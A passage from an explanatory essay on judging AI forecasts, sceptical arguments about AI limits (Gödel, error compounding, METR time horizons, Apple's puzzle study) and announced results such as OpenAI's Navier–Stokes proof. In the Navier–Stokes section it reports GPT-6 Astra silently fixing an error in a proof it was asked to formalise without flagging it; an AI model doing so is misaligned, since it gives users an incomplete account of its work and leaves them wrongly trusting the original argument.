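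Forecasters can also change their estimates too much. One question on Metaculus asks for the date when an AI system will be able to pass a university entrance test, play video games and fool judges into thinking it is human. According to Alexander, the predicted date started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, before falling sharply in April 2022. The papers that appeared around then mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. In July 2026 the predicted date was August 2028, and October 2032 for a harder version that includes assembling a model. Alexander had described the site's estimates in 2022 as the late 2020s or early 2030s, so they have changed very little in four years of rapid progress. Anyone who took the later dates of 2021 as a sign that AI was slowing down, or the fall in 2022 as evidence of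 something new, was probably reading too much into changes in the forecasts.

### Why nobody can score these dates yet

In 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists.

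A vote is a reasonable way to settle a question that has no objective test, but panellists must then predict their colleagues' opinion of the technology as well as the technology itself. Under looser definitions, researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, while 3.9% thought it impossible. A small online survey like this is weak evidence of what researchers in general think, but it shows how hard it would be to judge whether anyone's predicted date was right.

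Even a perfect definition of AGI wouldn't help much in judging forecasts of its arrival for some years. Suppose Anna gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and Ben gives it 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, Ben will have given that outcome 90% and Anna 50%, so the likelihood ratio in Ben's favour is only 1.8. If it has arrived, the ratio in Anna's favour is 5. Neither result would prove that one of them was a bad forecaster, because both had considered it possible.

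In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the 38 shorter-term questions that have resolved had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Short-term accuracy therefore hasn't yet helped to show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The next test comes in 2030, when the tournament will resolve a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he says so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

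## What arguments say that AI cannot do something, and how have they held up?

Some sceptics not only predict that AI will fail at something but also explain why it must. Their mechanism arguments name the process that would produce or prevent a result, so that other people can check each step. The boldest sceptics conclude that no machine could ever match human thought. Others claim only that today's methods have a built-in limit, or start from a task at which the best current systems failed.

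### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules that would let a computer list every provable statement. If such a system is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that it can't prove. Gödel showed how to construct one, usually called G, which amounts to "this system cannot prove G". A consistent system can't prove G, because doing so would lead to a contradiction, so G is true.

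The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1959 that no computer program is equivalent to a human mind. He reasoned that any program for doing mathematics is equivalent to a formal system, and that a mathematician who understands the program can see that its Gödel sentence is true, although the program can't prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and suggested that the brain relies on quantum effects that no ordinary computer can reproduce.

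Most scholars reject the argument, usually because of the step where the mathematician "sees" that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a program can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. Nobody could check this for a system complicated enough to reproduce a human mind, and since people often contradict themselves, such a system might well be inconsistent. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied that a similar trick works against Lucas. Lucas can't consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", but everyone else can see that it is true.

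Even a sound version of Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem would imply little about what AI can do in practice. Mathematicians guess, test their guesses and make mistakes, and a machine that worked this way would not need to be a consistent formal system. AI systems now solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath. Their success makes the theorem a poor reason to expect machines to be bad at mathematics, though it doesn't refute Lucas, who made no claim about test scores.

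### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

More recently, Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024) to have proved that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the computing time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic computer to handle. Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that their theorem doesn't support this conclusion.

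The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves suitably more often than a random choice would. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of suitable ones in situation s, she needs

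Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here n is the size of the description of the situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. This is a very weak requirement. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable, the program has to succeed only slightly more than 1% of the time.

Van Rooij and colleagues then connect Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which theorists already regard as intractable. Someone receives inputs with yes-or-no labels and must find out which of two cases holds: either a short program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and conclude that the first case holds if it beat chance, and the second if it didn't. Her method would solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method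 can exist.

Guerzhoy objects that the source of the examples changes partway through the proof. Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour, but those in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including one whose pattern is hidden. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. A method that fails on such scrambled data doesn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, but it might still learn human behaviour well. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program can produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

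He also shows that the proof would rule out things computers already do. The mathematics stays the same if we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The proof would then imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks had learned to do it by 2012.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including some that produce unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that human working memory is too small for people to run every algorithm in their heads, and that when they use pen and paper, the written steps may make the pattern easier to learn. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, so predicting them would be an odd test of human-like intelligence.

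Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like intelligence is learnable. A proof that it isn't would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and would have to allow for learning systems whose design happens to suit that behaviour. Language models beat chance in a huge range of situations, but their success doesn't settle whether human-like intelligence is learnable. The theorem concerns how computing time grows as the problem size n increases, so success at one size can't refute it. It doesn't predict failure at any particular size either.

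In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue instead that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will capture, and that machines therefore can't cope with open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments. In such an environment, even a very long record of the past doesn't show the full range of what could happen next. But people also act in these environments without accurate models of them, and they make many mistakes, so showing that no model can be exact doesn't show that a machine couldn't do about as well as people.

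### LeCun's argument that errors compound

LeCun's best-known argument applies only to LLMs of the current type. They are "autoregressive", which means that they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the probability that n steps in a row all succeed is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

For e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is about one chance in 23,000. LeCun presented the argument in 2023 on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) credits him and others with describing these models as "exponentially diverging diffusion processes".

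To find the length of task at which the chance of success is 50%, we set (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.5 and solve for n:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e).

This gives about 69 steps for e = 0.01 and 693 for e = 0.001. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue for optimism. Reducing the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% makes the longest feasible task ten times as long, but it raises the score on a test of single steps only from 99% to 99.9%, which can make progress seem to be running out.

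The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the system never corrects a mistake. If the system corrects a share c of its errors, the formula should use the rate of uncorrected errors, e(1 − c), in place of e.

| Errors per step | Share corrected | Steps at 50% success | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 69 | 0.004% |
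| 1% | 90% | 693 | 37% |
| 1% | 99% | 6,931 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 69,314 | 99% |

These figures assume that repairs take few extra steps and don't cause new errors. The chance of success still falls exponentially with length, so LeCun is right that any constant rate of uncorrected errors will ruin a long enough task. But this is also true of people. To show that LLMs are doomed at some useful length, he would need to show that the rate of uncorrected errors can't fall below a certain level, which the formula doesn't do.

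The assumption of a constant error rate also proved wrong, at first in a way that made matters worse for LLMs. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model in this experiment was getting the total right less than half the time.

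To find out why, the researchers inserted false answers into the record of earlier turns. Models made more new errors when the record of their own answers contained more errors. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* reports something similar for multiplication. The models predicted the last digit of a product more accurately when they were shown the correct earlier digits, even though the last digit depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied. One explanation is that an LLM learns to continue a text in the same manner, so it is likely to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

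The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out intermediate work before they answer. These models could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet added up 432. At the same accuracy, leading models that answered without intermediate work managed no more than six. GPT-5 still writes one token at a time, but by LeCun's formula its result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

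Looking up and adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where a system must also decide what to do next. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their test as necessary for long practical tasks, but not sufficient.

### METR's time horizons and Ord's half-life

METR's measurements come closer to real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. The paper used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

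The time horizon has since grown faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, which is as far as METR's tasks can measure reliably.

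These horizons measure how long a task takes a person, so we can't convert them directly into LeCun's steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a simple link between the two. He proposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work that the task would take a person. If T is its 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

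0.5^(t/T).

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. T is a half-life, so the chance of success halves with every additional T minutes of work. A system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve, and he took this as a sign that the systems of early 2025 rarely recovered from mistakes.

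Under Ord's model, LeCun's worry still partly holds. An 80% time horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon only about a seventieth. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours could be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to 14 minutes, which would rule out many uses in which nobody checks the result. But the model also implies that the chance of failure per minute of human work has fallen from 18% for GPT-4, which had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes, to about 0.07% for a system with a 16-hour horizon.

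The models probably improved partly because they got better at correcting errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at changing its approach after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 often repeated the same failed action. Both struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or when they had to look for relevant information.

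METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer can grade all of them, none involves working with others, and limits on resources are loose. A 16-hour horizon on such tasks doesn't mean a system can replace an employee for two days.

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. His constant-rate model predicts 80% horizons about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but the measured ones are four to six times shorter. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord concluded in 2026 that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, LeCun's formula is too pessimistic about long tasks.

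Zhao replies that METR's curves can't show this, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose a system completes 90% of easy one-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so its overall success rate is 50%. If its failure rate stays constant during each task, it will complete 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, or 41% overall. But someone who saw only the overall figures would expect a constant failure rate to give 25% at two hours, and might wrongly conclude that the system fails less often as a task goes on.

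Running each task more than once can show which explanation is right. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a similarly difficult two-hour task, which is 41% of the time in the example. If the failure rate falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second hour of a long run than in the first hour of a new one, so the two-hour run should succeed more often.

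When Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results counted against both a falling rate and a constant one. In the newer data, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao lists several assumptions that the data can't confirm, and adds that an apparent rise could mean only that human working time is a rough measure of difficulty. The data therefore don't yet show whether long tasks are harder or easier for AI than LeCun's formula implies.

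### Apple's puzzle experiment

In June 2025 a team at Apple reported a failure that many people took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

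The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. The reasoning models did better than ordinary LLMs on puzzles of medium difficulty, but as the puzzles got harder, both kinds ended up solving almost none. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less intermediate work, although they had plenty of room for more. Even when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving the puzzle, they failed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

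In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiment. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. No solution exists for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but Apple counted failures on these impossible cases against the models. Lawsen also argues that the models stopped early on the Tower of Hanoi because the list of moves was too long, and quotes one that stopped for this reason. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, their answers were very accurate, but there were too few trials to measure the accuracy properly.

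The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple removed the impossible cases. The objection about length is much weaker. Lawsen's own calculation shows that, at ten tokens a move, the models had room for 12 disks. Most failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues also report in their revised paper that the models typically made their first illegal move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. If lack of space had been the only problem, the models would have made correct moves until they ran out of it.

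Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that the length of the answer no longer mattered, but the model still failed once there were about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse and often got stuck in loops. But on River Crossing, the model easily solved versions with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

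It also had little trouble with boats for two. This weakens one of the Apple team's main replies, that River Crossing still supported their conclusion because the models they tested had failed with only three pairs and a boat for two. The failure was specific to particular models and did not occur in a different one released the same year.

LeCun's formula doesn't fully explain the results on the Tower of Hanoi. If the first mistake typically came at about move 40, a constant error rate would be around 1.7% a move. At that rate, a model would fail about four in ten puzzles with five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them, so the error rate must have been higher on the larger puzzles. The reason may be that LLMs have trouble picking out exactly the right token when a task involves many similar ones, as *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes. Its formula for such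 errors matches the measured rates on several tasks, including some where the prompt contained the algorithm. If this explanation is correct, the models could work out how to solve the puzzle but made mistakes in carrying out the steps.

A company laboratory then got LLMs past the collapse by organising them differently. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They used a separate call to an LLM for each move and gave it only the information needed for that move. They also discarded badly formatted answers, which are more likely to be wrong, and repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If an LLM gives the right answer with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, the right answer wins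 with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, and the system has a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle. Without voting, the chance would be about one in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. Each move needs only slightly more than four answers on average. The researchers found that fairly small LLMs without special training in reasoning were good enough.

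This result counters the claim that LLMs can't carry out a long procedure accurately, but it doesn't show that they can plan one, because the researchers had divided the task into steps in advance. Voting works only if the LLM's mistakes differ from one answer to the next. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) distinguishes random slips, which do differ, from gaps in knowledge, which produce the same mistake every time. A gap in knowledge can therefore make most of the answers wrong, and the vote then selects the mistake.

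How far Apple's conclusion holds depends on whether models are allowed to write programs to solve the problems. Shojaee and colleagues object to this, comparing their test to a maths problem set to be solved by hand, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands it. That is reasonable for a study of how models reason. But people who cite the paper usually want to know what AI can do, and an engineer who needs the answer doesn't care whether it came from a program. The experiment showed that several models from early 2025 couldn't carry out long, exact procedures on their own, but not that LLMs can't reason or that systems built from them can't do long tasks.

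### What LeCun and Marcus claim now

LeCun hasn't softened his view. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta and now works at his own company, AMI, on "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as calling LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

LeCun now relies more on an argument about data. The Vietnamese article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* describes it. A typical LLM may learn from 20 trillion tokens of text, or about 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that a machine can't learn what a small child knows about the physical world from text alone.

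The comparison rightly suggests that much of human knowledge comes from outside books. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of what someone can learn from them, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, while text is much less repetitive. Children who are blind from birth take in far less data and still develop human intelligence. AI companies train their leading models on images as well as text, so a shortage of visual data needn't be a permanent limit on LLMs.

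Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of LLMs, has a different objection. He has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that neural networks don't reliably apply abstract rules to cases unlike those they learned from, and that AI needs to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. He gave a 2022 essay the title *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and his article on Apple's results asked whether they were *A knockout blow for LLMs?*

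The time horizons since 2022 are strong evidence against a wall, if that meant an end to rapid progress. Marcus has more support if he meant that neural networks would need help from symbolic tools, since many of today's systems write and run programs while they work. But nobody has shown that they need these tools to reason, and some of the progress, such as GPT-5's 2,176 additions, came from better training of the network itself.

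LeCun's central claim, that LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence, is still untested, and so is his claim that world models can. Marcus's claim that only a hybrid of neural networks and symbols will reach it is also open. As with the AAAI question, the answer may depend on what counts as an LLM.

### Limits that anyone can test

LeCun made a much more definite claim in a January 2022 interview. He said that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, that no text explains this, and that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text. Within about a year, LLMs were answering such questions correctly. They may have learned the answer from discussions of his example, but they can also answer many variations on it. The prediction was wrong, but it was more useful than a vague doubt because its failure taught people something about how much physical knowledge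 text contains.

At the end of 2024, Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten specified tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing reliable programs of more than 10,000 lines, writing Oscar-worthy film scripts, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Most of the other arguments either don't name a limit or need another premise before they do.

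| Argument | What would count against it | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | a flaw in the reasoning, since no test score could | most scholars think they have found one |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | a flaw in the proof, since success at one size isn't enough | Guerzhoy has identified one |
| LeCun on compounding errors | success on long tasks, but only if he names a minimum error rate | he hasn't named one, and measured rates have fallen |
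| Shojaee and colleagues on puzzles | LLMs solving much larger puzzles | LLMs have done so with voting and separate calls |
| LeCun on pushing a table | an LLM giving the right answer | LLMs give it |
| Marcus's bet | AI doing eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | undecided |

Apple's experiment accurately describes several models from early 2025. It became a claim about the future only when people read the collapse at eight disks as a limit on LLMs in general. To support that claim, they needed a reason why the next model, or a better arrangement of the same models, would fail at the same point. The people who said that polywater and cold fusion weren't real could give that kind of reason.

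A clear test can still mislead people who look only at who won. If AI can do seven of the ten tasks at the end of 2027, Marcus will win his bet, but anyone who relied on him and expected AI to make little progress will have been badly wrong.

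## When is it right to doubt an announced AI result?

An announced result is easier to check than a supposed limit on AI. People who doubt a company's report are questioning its accuracy, and may still believe that AI could soon achieve the feat. Others can check the report by searching the literature, testing the system themselves or going through a proof line by line.

One announcement usually contains several claims. If a company reports that its AI has solved an open problem, readers will assume that the solution is correct and new, and that the AI did most of the work. Each of these can be false while the others are true, and each needs a different check.

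### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that records which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom objected almost at once. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

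The solutions were real but already published. Bloom's doubt deserved a lot of weight because he knew what the label on his site meant and anyone could look up the papers. GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding them, since a solution can go unnoticed for decades in a paper that specialists have never read.

People who doubted Weil's announcement were right, but the episode was poor evidence that AI couldn't solve open problems. A forecast based on that doubt would have failed about three months later. In January 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, reported that AI tools had solved another Erdős problem more or less on their own, and that nobody had found the result in earlier work.

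### Claude Mythos and the charge of marketing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that only selected organisations would get access. Critics called this marketing, and they had some reason to. Calling a product too dangerous to release makes it look powerful, and outsiders without access couldn't check the claim. OpenAI had also held back its model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in full nine months later.

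The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did have access to Mythos and ran its own tests. One of them simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later round.

One genuine success is enough to show that a system can do something, so the first round already showed that the ability was not invented. But ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often the system succeeds, since three successes in ten are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three successes in the first round to six in the second could also be luck. If the true rate had been 45% in both rounds, the two results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time.

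The simulated network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the test couldn't show how Mythos would do against a well-guarded company. The test didn't confirm everything Anthropic had claimed about flaws in real software, either. But the model could carry out the attack, so although Anthropic may well have wanted publicity, the critics were wrong to treat that motive as a reason to think the announcement had little substance.

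### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim themselves. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5%. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and said the model "saturates" the benchmark, meaning there is almost no room left for a higher score. On the same day the foundation published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

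The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, carries out its moves and manages the growing record of play. The foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness, which is not specific to any one company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing that record. The news site The Next Web summed up the objection in the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

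That objection is right if the aim is to compare models. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in July, and the foundation treats 62.7% as Astra's comparable score. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30% would credit Astra with work done by the software around it. The higher figure is more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's software.

The doubt doesn't apply to the progress since March, because even the score with the standard harness is more than a hundred times the best score at the benchmark's release. The foundation also said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI, which would be a much larger claim that neither score could establish.

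### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. They call the second outcome a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that a blow-up can happen. About 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model had found a proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

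The earliest doubt was that outsiders had nothing to read. Stan (2026) raised it in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, after OpenAI announced the result on a call with reporters. It was a good reason to withhold judgement until OpenAI published the paper and the Lean code. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* acknowledged that this doubt no longer applied, and added that the published claim was narrower than the announcement had suggested.

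Clay's official statement gives four ways to win the prize. Two require a proof that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. The other two require an example of a breakdown and allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. OpenAI's example uses such a force. Scientific American reported that the example solved the problem as Clay wrote it, but that many experts had imagined the problem without the force and some might call the result a loophole. That objection is about the result's importance, which checking the proof cannot settle.

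Another doubt was about what the Lean code proves. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem at the top of the file follows from the axioms, but people must still check that it is the theorem they care about. To trust the written paper's argument, they must also compare the paper with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) did this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the code and the paper don't match.

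They explain the danger with a school-level example. Suppose someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and factorises it as

(x − 1)(x + 1)².

This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression gives 1 and the factorised one gives −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and his co-authors gave the faulty proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model corrected the mistake without flagging it and returned code that Lean accepted. The theorem was true and the code was sound, but the written proof was still wrong.

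One mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns an estimate of the size of a function, which the paper calls N⁻¹F, in terms of another function, F. Leaving out some detail, the paper claims that

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄,

where the subscript is the number of derivatives that the measure of size takes into account. The closest theorem in the Lean code has m + 5 in place of m + 4. The code therefore proves a weaker statement, since it needs information about one more derivative of F. The cause is that the paper and the code add up different series. Both series have a finite sum, so this mismatch alone is no reason to think the paper's estimate is false. In another place, the code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different argument.

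Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code supports the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Their study gives mathematicians good reason to read the paper as carefully as any other, but it is not evidence that the blow-up result has failed.

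People have also questioned how much of the work was the AI's. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, told different groups of agents to try different versions, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success on a related problem and passed promising ideas between groups. Two days after the announcement, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted that the paper acknowledges both mathematicians and AI models. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's statement of the problem, said he was thrilled that it was solved and called those two the heroes of the story. These facts are reasons to give the AI less credit, but not to doubt that the proof is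 correct.

By late November 2026 OpenAI's claim was well regarded but not formally accepted. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed to have proved a blow-up with no outside force. Nobody can fully check their proof until they release a file of numerical data, but doubt about it doesn't affect OpenAI's result.

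### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three of them for errors less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that a single sign error had spoiled an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

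Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that figure counts only the fatal mistakes found after a day, so it isn't an error rate. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. How much to trust a result should therefore depend on how it was checked. A result with Lean code deserves much more trust than one without it, provided someone has confirmed that the code states the right theorem. A result that only the model has checked deserves about as much trust as an unreviewed paper by a capable author who sometimes makes sign errors.

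Press reports disagreed about how much the results had been checked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that an advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI had confirmed them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the group had not endorsed them. The group's advice on how to publish the papers is easy to mistake for a judgement that they are correct.

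OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Results selected this way can't show how reliable the model is, just as hand-picked stories can't show how often experts are wrong. But the selection hardly affects how to judge a particular proof, because a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed.

Outsiders had got further in checking some of the later claims. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, but they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page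 written proof, which OpenAI still hadn't published.

### How a test score can mislead

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the AI found it. A benchmark score is harder to interpret because it depends on the test, how developers prepared the system for it, and who graded the answers.

Contamination occurs when test problems or their answers were in a system's training data. If a share c of the problems leaked and the system gets all of those right, while it can solve a share a of new problems, its score will be

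c + (1 − c)a.

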